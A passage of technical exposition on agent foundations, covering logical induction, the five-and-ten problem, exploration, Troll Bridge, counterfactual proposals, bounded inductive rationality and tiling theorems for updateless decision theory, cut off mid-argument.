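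Polynomial time means that the trader's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

To see how this forces good beliefs, suppose a program prints 1 on every even-numbered day, but the theorem prover takes years to confirm each output. A trader that uses this pattern can buy shares in "the program prints 1 today" on even days whenever they cost less than $0.90, making at least $0.10 on each share. If the price were below $0.90 on infinitely many even days, its profits would be unlimited. So the price on even days must eventually stay above $0.90, and by the same argument above $0.99, long before the outputs are proved. For remote digits of pi, where no fast program seems able to find a pattern, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near $0.10.

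An ordinary program can compute prices that meet the criterion. The construction in *Logical Induction* starts from the fact that any single trader has prices at which it makes no trades. If a trader buys below $0.70 and sells above it, the reasoner posts $0.70. The reasoner then goes through a list of all the traders and combines their orders into those of one "supertrader" that includes more traders each day. Posting prices at which the supertrader does not trade prevents every trader on the list from exploiting the reasoner.

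The criterion also covers sentences about the agent. If a fast program can find a pattern in the agent's output, a logical inductor learns to predict that output. The University of Cambridge's talk announcement *Logical Induction* lists accurate beliefs about the inductor's own current beliefs among the theory's guarantees. The price of the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below $0.50" settles very close to $0.50, much as Christiano's self-describing probabilities give such a sentence 1/2. No trader can profit from the contradiction, because a trader's orders have to change gradually with the price and so can't switch from buying to selling at exactly $0.50. A logical inductor also learns to trust its own later prices, which matters for judging successors.

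### An estimate that nothing corrects

These guarantees don't extend to what would follow from an action that the agent never takes. Suppose the agent faces the choice between a $5 note and a $10 note every day, and on day n it runs this program:

```
def A_n():
    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10):
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

Here E_n is the expected value according to that day's prices. Suppose the agent gives taking the $10 a probability of only 0.001, and divides this as follows:

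- It takes the $10 and gets $10: 0.0001.
- It takes the $10 and gets nothing: 0.0009.

The agent's expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is (0.0001 × 10 + 0.0009 × 0) / 0.001 = $1, so it takes the $5 instead. Its overall expected payoff was 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 1 = $4.996, which is almost exactly the $5 it gets, but it has learned nothing about the $10 note.

Traders may never remove the error. "The agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" contradicts the code of U(), so anyone who sells a share in it for $0.0009 keeps the money. If the price stayed there, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling a share every day. But the agent never takes the $10, so traders also profit by selling shares in "the agent takes the $10", and that price has to fall too. Suppose that price is $0.001/n² on day n, and the agent still assigns nine tenths of that probability to getting nothing. Selling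 one share in the contradictory sentence every day then brings in less than $0.0015 in total, while the estimate for taking the $10 stays at $1 forever.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a logical inductor that behaves in this way. One trader starts with most of the market's wealth and trades in *conditional contracts*, which the market refunds if their condition turns out false. The trader uses its wealth to push the estimate for taking the $5 to its true value and the estimate for taking the $10 to about zero, so the agent takes the $5. The trader loses nothing, because its contracts about the $5 were accurate and the market refunds its contracts about the $10, and it can do the same the next day.

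Garrabrant's example shows only that the criterion permits the mistake. A commenter on the post pointed out that an inductor that gives probability 1 to everything already proved would take the $10 here, since there is a short proof of what each note is worth. The example represents decisions where no such proof is available in time, which are the ones the agent needs estimates for. Another commenter suggested giving extra money to traders who bet that each action has at least some small probability. That wouldn't work, because the misleading trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10, whatever probability the inductor gives that action.

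### Forcing the agent to explore

The usual remedy is therefore to make the agent take every action now and then. Garrabrant's version adds two lines to the program:

```
def A_n():
    if P_n(A_n = 5)  < 0.01: return 5
    if P_n(A_n = 10) < 0.01: return 10
    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10):
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

The agent now takes any action that it is more than 99% sure it won't take. If it always took the $5, it would become sure of this, and the rule would then make it take the $10. When it does, traders who bet that taking the $10 yields only $1 lose $9 per contract. After enough of these losses they run out of money, and the agent's estimate for taking the $10 moves to $10. From then on the agent takes the $10 in about 99% of rounds or more, so it averages at least $9.95.

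This is called *epsilon-exploration*, after the Greek letter usually used for the small probability. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat exploration rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds.

A commenter on the post *An environment for studying counterfactuals* called exploration a hack, arguing that an agent is naturally unsure what it will do because it hasn't finished thinking and might still find a good argument for any option. A correct decision theory, the commenter said, should need no more uncertainty than that. Another commenter objected that almost all algorithms for the *multi-armed bandit* problem explore. In that problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. But the gambler explores to gain information for later rounds, while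 an agent that faces a decision once explores only so that its conditional probabilities are defined. The poster agreed that exploration is a hack but was content to rely on it for the time being.

Acting randomly is also risky in practice, because an agent that makes thousands of decisions and takes a random action in 1% of them will sooner or later take a disastrous one.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. A theft on an exploration round might go well, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single anomaly is worth punishing. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent whose policy was to steal. Exploring therefore shows the agent the result of stealing unpredictably, when it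 needs to know the result of having a policy of stealing.

Garrabrant builds a version of Newcomb's problem that exposes the same flaw. The agent receives the note it takes, plus a bonus of up to $100 that depends on how strongly its logical inductor predicts that it will take the $5. Suppose the agent nearly always takes the $5 and the bonus is $90, so it earns $95. On the rare rounds when it explores, it takes the $10 and earns $100, because the inductor didn't predict the exploration and the bonus is unchanged. The agent learns that taking the $10 earns $5 more and begins to take it. The inductor learns to predict this, the bonus disappears, and the agent ends up with about $10 a round. For the same reason, it learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it.

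If the predictor could tell when the agent was about to explore, the agent would learn the right lesson. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a way to arrange this, called *early exploration*. An early, weak stage of the inductor decides whether to explore, and a stronger predictor can predict that decision. But the later stages of the agent's own inductor can predict it too. When the decision is not to explore, they again assign the untaken action a probability near zero, so the original problem returns.

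### Choosing a policy for facts one has already computed

Updateless decision theory handles some problems with predictors by choosing a policy before looking at the evidence. The second obstacle Garrabrant describes is that a logical inductor has no obvious way to do this when the evidence is a mathematical fact.

In his example, the agent has already computed a bit, 0 or 1, that a powerful predictor hasn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets an extra $100 or so, provided that the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, which pays $5 in one case and about $110 in the other, or $57.50 on average. But an agent that knows the bit is 0 gains nothing by taking the $5, and an agent that knows the bit is 1 can no longer affect what it would have done if the bit were 0. So the agent always takes the $10 and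 gets $10.

A Bayesian agent could go back to its prior and choose as if it did not know the bit. A logical inductor can't do this because its probabilities don't come from a prior that it can return to. If the agent expects to learn the bit later, it would rather commit to the better policy now, so it would want to replace its own decision rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents that maximise expected utility, including several updateless ones, keep their properties over time.

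### Troll Bridge

The two lines that force exploration are a probabilistic form of Nesov's rule, often called the *chicken rule*, that an agent should take any action it has proved it won't take. Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits the result to Sam Eisenstat, presents a problem in which this protection causes the failure.

An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth 10, getting blown up −10, and not crossing 0. For an agent that acts only on proofs, a dumb reason would be an inconsistency in its logic. The world in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* has the same structure, and an agent that relies on Peano arithmetic does badly there too. Its failure is excusable because it can't prove that its logic is consistent and has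 no way of accepting a small risk.

An agent that uses probabilities should be able to accept one. Let P be its probabilities, and suppose that P gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes, and that PA can prove this about P. The agent and its world are:

```
def A():
    if P(A() = cross) == 0: return cross
    if P(A() = stay)  == 0: return stay
    if E(U() | A() = cross) > E(U() | A() = stay):
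        return cross
    return stay

def U():
    if A() == stay: return 0
    if P(A() = cross) == 0: return -10
    return 10
```

The first line of A() is the chicken rule, and if the agent crosses because of that line, the troll counts the crossing as dumb. Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Reason inside PA, and assume □S, that PA proves S.
2. Then the agent gives S probability 1.
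3. Suppose the agent crosses. According to its code, either it gave crossing probability 0, or it gave both actions a positive probability and expected more from crossing.
4. If it gave crossing a positive probability, then being certain of S, it expected −10 from crossing. It expected 0 from staying, so it would have stayed.
5. So it gave crossing probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge. The payoff is −10.
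6. Steps 3 to 5 show that S follows from □S, so PA ⊢ □S → S.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ S.
8. The agent is therefore certain of S. It expects −10 from crossing, and it stays.

Step 8 assumes that the agent does not actually assign probability 0 to crossing. This is true if PA proves no falsehoods and the agent assigns probability 0 only to sentences that PA refutes. If such an agent assigned probability 0 to crossing, PA would have proved that the agent doesn't cross, but the first line would make it cross.

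So the troll's condition is never met, and it seems that an agent that simply expects crossing to go well could cross and collect 10. The agent that refuses does so because it has become certain that crossing would end badly, not because it is weighing a risk. If it thought there was a 1% chance that it would cross for a dumb reason, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and it ought to cross. The proof also works if the explosion's penalty is only 0.000001.

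The chicken rule was supposed to prevent spurious proofs by keeping PA from proving that the agent won't take an action. Here it still keeps PA from proving that the agent won't cross, and the proof of S doesn't rely on PA proving that. But the rule also gives the agent a second way to cross, and the proof of S shows that this would be the only way left once the agent believed S. If a designer deletes the rule, the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem can return.

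Small changes to the program don't help much. One reader pointed out that the argument depends on what the agent does when the two expected values are equal. But if the designer makes crossing the default, changing the troll to blow up the bridge after a tie as well restores the proof. Random exploration doesn't help much either, since a coin toss is also a dumb reason to cross. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that uses a logical inductor and explores might cross successfully for a long time, earning 10 each round, until it finds the proof and stops. The post leaves out the details of that case.

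Some readers doubt that the argument applies to an agent with limited time. Step 2 assumes that the agent believes everything PA can prove. A real agent might not have found the proof of S and might cross because its estimate looks good. In that case, the existence of a proof doesn't imply that it crossed for a dumb reason. Demski answers that the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds, and that it will eventually find this one. A full argument would presumably have to replace "PA proves S" with "the agent finds a proof of S in time", as Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem does for DupocBot.

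An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which only adjusts its estimates based on the rewards it gets, may also fail to cross if the troll punishes exploration. But it crosses forever if it starts out optimistic enough, whereas the logical agent ends up refusing to cross whatever it believed at first.

### Whether the agent is reasoning badly

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* defended the agent. In one reader's version, the proof-based agent reasons: "If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea. Then I have proved that my logic is consistent, so it is inconsistent, and the bridge will blow up." Staying sounds sensible when put this way. Another reader compared the agent to one that acts only if it can be sure its logic is consistent. That agent never acts because it is looking for a certainty that doesn't exist, but its reasoning contains no error.

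Demski objected with an example from chess. Suppose a player could put the queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. The player would be wrong to reason, "Only bad players put their queen in danger, and a bad player would bungle the next three moves, so I shouldn't do it." The player has to work out what the move leads to before judging whether it is bad. The agent at the bridge reverses this order. It treats crossing as evidence that something is wrong with it, and expects crossing to turn out badly for that reason.

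After the exchange, Demski conceded that a player whose skill varies from day to day can reasonably take a foolish-looking move as a sign that more mistakes will follow. Demski also allowed that the proof-based agent may be closer to this player than to the confused one. That agent can't prove the bridge safe and never takes unproved risks, so it has an independent reason not to cross. The probabilistic agent lacks such a reason, because it could treat crossing as a calculated risk. Its only ground for certainty about the explosion is an argument that assumes it will accept the conclusion.

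Another commenter's diagnosis may be the best. Someone outside who knew the agent's code and saw it start to cross would be right to expect an explosion, so the agent's conditional is correct as a prediction from an observation, but the agent uses it to make a choice. An EDT agent makes the same move when it pays the predictor who writes about termites, because paying would be good news about its house. Both treat their own action as evidence, which at the bridge is evidence about the agent's own sanity.

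An agent can fail to correct its estimate for the $10 note without using any proofs, simply because it never tries that option. The exact form of the problem may come from the brittleness of formal logic and from features of the models that no real agent would share, but this failure does not depend on them.

### If I had acted differently, my code would have been different

Some researchers want to give up logical counterfactuals. In 2020, Jessica Taylor, who worked on logical induction, proposed two ways to do without them. Taylor reasoned that nobody has a good account of worlds in which a fixed program returns something other than its actual output, and that there may never be one, because such worlds contain contradictions.

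The first proposal, *counterfactual nonrealism*, is that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know its own output, so it considers several outcomes possible and can compare conditionals such as "if I take the $10, I get $10". Once it knows what it did, these conditionals are no longer useful. Nonrealism describes proof-based agents quite well and has the same weaknesses. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent may become certain of its action too early, which can make its conditionals about the other note spurious. Taylor accepted that nonrealism probably needs the chicken rule, and that Troll Bridge is then a problem for it. Nonrealism also makes it hard for one agent to judge another's decision, because an agent that has done more computing will find most of the other's conditionals trivial.

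Taylor came to prefer the second proposal, *policy-dependent source code*. Suppose a robot reads its own code, A, and goes left, then later asks what would have happened if it had gone right. Code A goes left, so a robot that went right would have had some other code, B, and would have read B. That world is consistent, though its programmers presumably wrote something different.

This works well in the five-and-ten problem, without a chicken rule. Even if the agent has proved that its own code, A, takes the $5, it considers taking the $10 by imagining an agent with different code. The proof doesn't apply to that code, so the original agent can see that the imagined one gets $10. In the troll bridge problem, the result depends on which other code the agent imagines. It might imagine its own program with an exception added to make it cross this bridge. Taylor acknowledged that such an arbitrary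 exception is the kind of dumb reason for crossing that a troll might punish.

The choice of code B is the weak point in general, and Demski criticized it. Suppose the agent has learned over many rounds that going left is highly rewarded. The most likely worlds in which its code would still make it go right may be strange, and some of them may happen to be very rewarding. Consider programs that go left except in about one of every N rounds, when they go right. If a tenth of the worlds that contain such programs are exceptionally rewarding, then by about N = 10 the agent will find an exception that looks worth imitating. It might then go right in a tenth of all rounds, even in a world where going right is never rewarded.

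Taylor replied that the alternative is stranger. If an agent that always takes the best option were to go right, it would be easier to believe that it wasn't such an agent after all than that going right was best. This is a fair point about what to believe after seeing someone go right, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should count good fortune in worlds it isn't in as a reason to act. A commenter suggested imagining the smallest possible change to the agent's code, so that the rest of the world stays ordinary. The agent then takes the $10, but the smallest change is a special exception, so the troll can still punish it.

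### Counterfactuals as beliefs of the agent

Demski moved towards the view, set out in 2021, that counterfactuals are subjective. An agent has beliefs of the form "if I did A, B would happen" just as it has other beliefs, and logic constrains them only weakly. If the agent does A and believes that B would follow, it must accept B. So an agent that has proved that crossing materially implies an explosion need not believe that the bridge would blow up if the agent crossed.

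One way to make this precise is to treat conditional probability as basic, as Hájek and other philosophers do, rather than define it as the ratio P(A and B) / P(A). It can then have a value even when P(A) is 0. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that is certain it will take the $5 can still expect $10 from taking the other note. At the bridge, it can reject the inference in step 4 from certainty about S to what it expects from crossing. Demski claimed that such an agent could be immune to both problems.

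However, the proposal allows the right answer without requiring it. An agent that expects $1 from the $10 note also obeys the constraint, as long as it never takes the note. And the ratio normally still applies whenever P(A) is above 0, however small, so an agent that gives crossing any such probability and is certain of S must expect −10. To avoid this, the agent would have to give crossing zero probability, or the theory would have to weaken the rule for ordinary cases too. Demski and Garrabrant had themselves warned that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't remove the puzzle, since intelligent agents do something when they decide, and a theory should describe it.

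### Learning what an option is worth

The remaining proposal doesn't require the agent to supply counterfactuals. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that faces a long series of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each. Their theory defines rewards only for the options the agent takes.

In each round the agent chooses an option and states an estimate of the reward it will get. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, for example all programs that run within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* has to meet two requirements:

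- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the tests must show that it doesn't keep its promises. Its record, the sum of the rewards minus the promises on those tests, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

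Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem the $5 note gives a reward of 0.5 and the $10 note a reward of 1. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises 1. Whenever the agent follows it, it gets exactly 1, so the total gap between rewards and promises stays at 0 however often the agent tests the hypothesis. The agent therefore has no grounds to reject it, and can estimate less than 1 in only finitely many rounds. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards in the long run, its average reward must approach 1, and it takes the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, and efficiently calculate that reward, its average reward will be at least that high in the long run.

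They show that such agents can be computed using an auction. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, up to the amount it has. The highest bidder decides the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. Suppose a hypothesis in favour of the $5 bids 0.5, and one in favour of the $10 bids 0.6, which is all it has. The second wins and receives a reward of 1. In the next round it can bid 1, and no other hypothesis can outbid it. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. The total allowance paid per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so no run of bad luck excludes it permanently.

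The auction removes the cause of the earlier failure, in which a rich trader in the logical inductor could keep the agent from taking the $10 by betting that it was worth nothing. A hypothesis in the auction can't lower another's bid. It can only outbid the other by promising a higher reward, which it must then deliver.

The agent still explores, because it has to test any hypothesis that keeps promising more reward than the agent expects, but no rule makes it act at random. Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rational agents must randomise to minimise *regret*, which is how much more reward they could have got by choosing otherwise. Their main reason is that minimising regret can mean minimising the rewards an agent actually gets.

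Their theory is partly a response to a decision that resembles the contrary program. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it chooses the second, so an agent that takes the second option always gets 0. An agent that knew all logical facts would know which option was better and therefore which it would choose, but this would make the other option better. The boundedly rational agent gets 0 whenever it tests the promise of 1, so it settles for 0.5.

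The same theorem applies to Troll Bridge. Suppose an explosion is worth 0, staying 0.5 and a safe crossing 1. If the troll lets the agent cross whenever the winning hypothesis recommends it, the hypothesis "cross, and get 1" is always accurate, and the agent learns to cross. A hypothesis based on the Löbian proof can recommend staying, but it can accurately predict a reward of only 0.5. If the troll instead regards every crossing that results from the auction as dumb, crossing always yields 0 and the agent learns to stay, which is the right choice in that case.

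These agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Two of them playing the Prisoner's Dilemma can settle into cooperation, even though each considers only the current round. The theorem covers almost any outcome in which each player gets more than it could guarantee by itself, so cooperation is possible but not certain.

The guarantees hold only in the limit, and an agent may choose badly for any finite number of rounds. It must also keep testing attractive promises forever, which is harmless with banknotes but not where a single failed test is fatal. An agent that covers all hypotheses that run within a given time must itself take longer than that, except in trivial cases. An agent might also choose a successor only once, with no earlier rounds from which to learn what each design is worth.

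## Trusting a later self without proof

Without earlier rounds to learn from, an agent has to judge a successor by how the successor will make decisions. If the agent requires a proof that whatever the successor does will be safe, Löb's theorem is an obstacle. But an agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need a proof, because it only has to expect at least as much utility from leaving a decision to its later self as from any other option.

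### Löb's theorem with probabilities

As Demski and colleagues recount, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The natural analogue would replace "Q is provable" with "Q has a high probability", for example:

**If a system proves "if Q has probability at least 0.9, then Q", it proves Q.**

This is false for any consistent system that knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Let Q be the sentence 0 = 1:

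1. The system proves 0 ≠ 1, so it also proves that 0 ≠ 1 has probability at least 0.99.
2. It follows that 0 = 1 has probability at most 0.01.
3. The system has therefore refuted "0 = 1 has probability at least 0.9".
4. A false statement implies everything, so the system proves "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 0.9, then 0 = 1".
5. By the analogue of Löb's theorem, the system would then prove 0 = 1, which a consistent system cannot do.

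When the subject is provability, step 3 doesn't work in Peano Arithmetic. Peano Arithmetic proves 0 ≠ 1, but it can't prove that it doesn't also prove 0 = 1, because that would prove its own consistency. By contrast, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must sum to 1, so a high probability for one forces a low probability for the other.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails for Christiano's self-describing probabilities at D3, the condition that whatever is provable is provably provable, because these probabilities assign certainty to statements about their own values only to within some positive margin. The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L has probability at least 0.9, then Q". With a margin of 0.001, the argument shows that Q follows if L has probability at least 0.901. Completing the proof requires the same conclusion for 0.9, which no positive margin gives.

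A probabilistic agent can therefore believe that whatever its later self considers very likely is probably true, without having to believe every statement. Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong did not prove that any agent of this kind tiles, that is, keeps approving successors like itself. Christiano's probabilities also could not be computed, a gap that logical inductors later filled.

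### Trust in later beliefs

Write E_n(X) for a logical inductor's estimate of a quantity X on day n, and f(n) for some later day. *Logical Induction* proves that

E_n(X) ≈ E_n(E_f(n)(X)),

where the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. Today's estimate is already the average of the estimates that the inductor thinks it may have later. If it were reliably lower, a trader could buy now and sell on day f(n).

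Garrabrant and colleagues explain that an inductor can satisfy this equation without trusting its later self. Suppose the inductor gives a sentence φ a probability of 0.5. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to φ being false and having a later price of 1, and 0.5 to φ being true and having a later price of 0. The expected later price is 0.5, which equals the current price, but the inductor expects its later self to be completely wrong about φ.

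The self-trust theorem rules this out. Let P_n(φ) be the price of φ on day n. Then, for any sentences φ_n, thresholds p_n and margins δ_n that meet certain conditions of computability,

E_n(1(φ_n) × Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)) ≳ p_n × E_n(Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)).

Here 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is a soft test of whether the later price is above the threshold p_n. It is 0 for prices up to p_n, rises linearly between p_n and p_n + δ_n, and is 1 for prices above that. The sign ≳ means the left side may be smaller than the right, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero. For example, conditional on its later price for a sentence being above 0.7, the inductor's present probability for that sentence is at least about 0.7.

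Suppose the threshold in the example is 0.9. Whenever the later price is above 0.9, φ is false, so the left side is 0. The inductor assigns probability 0.5 to such a price, so the right side is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and these values violate the theorem.

The test has to be soft because φ might be about its own later price. If φ is the sentence "on day f(n), the price of φ is at most 0.5", then φ is false whenever the price is above 0.5. A sharp test at 0.5 could therefore make the theorem false. The soft test avoids this because the price of such a sentence settles very close to 0.5, and the test gives almost no weight to a price only just above the threshold.

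### From later beliefs to later actions

If an agent is choosing between two bets whose payoffs it can't influence, trusting its later beliefs is enough for it to leave the choice until later. Let D be the amount by which the first bet pays more than the second. *Logical Induction* extends the equation for later estimates to cases where another quantity, computed from prices, multiplies X. Let this quantity be the stake that the later self puts on the first bet, which is 1 if it estimates D to be clearly positive, 0 if it estimates D to be negative, and something in between if D looks close to zero. The agent's expected gain from letting its later self decide, instead of always taking the second bet, is then

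E_n(stake × D) ≈ E_n(stake × E_f(n)(D)).

The right side can't be negative, because the later self stakes money only when its estimate of D is positive.

In most other decisions, the payoff of an action depends on the agent taking it, so the agent needs to estimate what would follow from each action, including those it won't take. Traders may never correct the estimates for untaken actions, so the present agent and its later self can share a mistake. The agent also has to evaluate "whatever I do then" without knowing what that will be.

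*Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction, due to Sam Eisenstat. The agent chooses 0 or 1 every day, forever, and a known function assigns a utility to every infinite sequence of actions. The agent can therefore recompute what it would have earned by acting differently, which supplies the counterfactuals that are normally missing. Suppose a rival program, B, offers to choose today's action. The argument that the agent should decline has three steps:

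1. The agent's estimate for "whatever I do today" equals its estimate for the particular action it will take.
2. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so this is at least as high as its estimate for the action that B would take.
3. The agent can compute what B would do, so "whatever B does" has the same estimate as that action.

To extend the argument to two days, the agent imagines following B today and asks what it would think tomorrow. By the same reasoning as before, it would then rather choose for itself than follow B for another day. Today's estimate equals the expected value of tomorrow's, so the agent already has that preference today. The argument can be extended to any fixed number of days.

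The number has to be fixed because the equalities hold only in the limit, and every extra day adds another small error. A swimmer might believe that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, and still stay on shore for fear of giving up. Step 3 is a more serious restriction because it covers only programs whose actions the agent can compute in advance, so the result doesn't apply to programs as powerful as the agent itself. Utility is a fixed function of the action sequence alone, so predictions of the agent stay the same when it imagines acting differently, and it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

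*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018), which LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page credits to a contributor called Diffractor, tries to cover rivals that the present agent can't compute. Each day, the agent outputs an action and the program that will act the next day. Diffractor argues that an expected-utility maximiser will always hand over to another one, given four assumptions:

- The agent's estimate for "whatever I do" equals its estimate for what it will actually do. This fails for a causal agent that keeps losing at matching pennies to a predictor. It rates heads and tails at 0.5 each, because the one it didn't play would have won, but it rates "whatever I play" at 0.
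- The environment is fair, so finding out that the agent takes an action is not in itself bad news about that action.
- By the time it acts, the later agent can compute what any rival program would do next. Otherwise, an agent that earns money by dancing but isn't sure of the steps might want to turn itself into a program that knows them. If it can see that program's next step, it can copy the step and keep its own way of deciding.
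- Given a fact about what happens in the meantime, the agent's estimate of its utility equals the estimate it expects its later self to have.

The last assumption is false in general. Suppose a coin will decide whether the agent gets 10 or 0, and neither the agent nor its later self sees the coin. Given heads, the agent expects 10, but it expects its later self, who won't know the coin landed heads, to expect 5. Diffractor thought the assumption should hold if the later self is sure to know the fact by then. In reply to a critical reader, Diffractor specified that the fact had to be settled on the day in question, and later expressed less confidence in the assumption.

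The proof also requires that the later self always take the action it rates highest, so it fails if the agent sometimes explores. But without exploration, the agent's estimates for actions it doesn't take may be nonsense. The assumptions are also exact equalities, which a logical inductor satisfies only in the limit.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

*Understanding Trust*, a 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues, looks for tiling theorems for updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations, so it seems to have no need to bind its later self. Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof of this. They also want tiling theorems for questions about AI systems, such as whether a system would keep its safeguards and when people can justifiably trust its decisions, but they say such theorems are far from giving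 much practical advice.

A standard example for UDT is Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Suppose the coin has landed heads. An agent following causal or evidential decision theory refuses, because paying now only loses $10. An agent following UDT pays, because a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 before the toss.

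Wei Dai first proposed a version of UDT, now called UDT 1.0, that considers one observation at a time. For an observation o, it chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

E(u | I respond to o with a).

Here *u* is the agent's utility, and the expected value always uses the agent's prior, not probabilities updated on *o*. "I respond to *o* with *a*" is a sentence in the agent's own language. Until the agent works out what it will do, it can treat each such sentence as possible.

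UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent can press a red or a green button. You then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second time, and ask it to choose again. The agent knows from the start that it will get $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. Let g be its prior probability that it presses green on the other occasion:

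- Pressing green is worth 10g.
- Pressing red is worth 5(1 − g).

Green is better only if g is above 1/3. If g is 0.2, green is worth $2 and red $4, so the agent presses red both times and gets $5. Its pessimism about its other choice is correct only because it reasons the same way on both occasions.

Dai corrected this in UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. It picks the policy π with the highest value of

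E(u | I follow π).

This agent presses green because green both times pays $10, while red both times pays $5 and the two mixed policies pay nothing. UDT 1.0 would also press green if the two occasions looked identical, because it would then be choosing a single response for both.

### Why the theorem for UDT 1.1 is trivial

Demski and colleagues model self-modification as an action that forces the agent to respond in certain ways to certain other observations. Each of these actions has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to.

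Any policy that includes self-modification therefore has an *effective policy* that produces the same behaviour without self-modification. If the original policy has the robot rewire itself in the morning so that it will sell at noon, the effective policy has it pretend to rewire itself and then choose to sell at noon.

The theorem assumes Policy Fairness, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Some such assumption is necessary because an environment could otherwise give agents less utility just for leaving themselves unmodified. Given Policy Fairness, every self-modifying policy has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which UDT 1.1 could choose instead. So UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

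The proof is short because the agent settles every response in one calculation, so its later self has no decisions left to make and the agent has nothing to trust it with. No powerful agent could work this way in practice, since it would have to settle in advance how to respond to everything it might ever observe. UDT 1.0 is a better test of the Vingean principle because it works out each response only when that response is needed.

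### A later action known only by its rule

For UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues begin by assuming Policy Coordination, which means that if a policy as a whole is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of its responses, judged separately, is also at least as good as the agent's own response. The button example violates it, because pressing green both times is the better policy but pressing green looks worse on each occasion.

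A tiling theorem follows quickly. The agent's effective policy is exactly as good as its actual policy, so by Policy Coordination each response in the effective policy is at least as good as the self-modifying action it replaces. But Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the result rests almost entirely on the assumption. The agent trusts itself because it believes that its decisions are good, not because of anything it knows about how it makes them.

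Their main theorem avoids this by having the agent reason about its decision rule. Suppose the agent is at observation o and could take a self-modifying action, *fix*, which would force it to respond to another observation, o′, with the action b. Let *pretend* be the harmless counterpart of *fix*. The theorem has five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying action forces exactly one response, to a different observation, and the forced response is not itself a self-modification.
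- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: *fix* is worth exactly as much as pretending to fix and then responding to o′ with b.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the agent expects at least as much from "whichever later action belongs to the best pair" as from the best pair of actions it can name.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the best response to o′, judged by itself, is also the response that belongs to the best pair.
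- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will respond to o′ by following UDT 1.0, but it needn't know which action this will produce.

E(u | o: a, o′: c) denotes the agent's expected utility given that it responds to o with *a* and to o′ with c. In each step below, *a* can be any ordinary action, meaning one that is not a self-modification.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, E(u | o: fix) = E(u | o: pretend, o′: b). The agent is conditioning on two explicit actions of its own.
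2. Pretending is an ordinary action, so this is at most the highest value of E(u | o: a, o′: b) for any *a*. The later action is still b.
3. This in turn is at most the highest value of E(u | o: a, o′: c) for any *a* and any c. The agent is still comparing explicit pairs of actions.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, this is at most the highest value of E(u | o: a, o′: J) for any *a*. Here J stands for "whichever later action belongs to the best pair". From this point on, the agent no longer names its later action and describes it only as the result of a calculation.
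5. By Action Coordination, the agent can replace J with R, "whichever later action is best by itself", without changing the value. This is the action that UDT 1.0 chooses.
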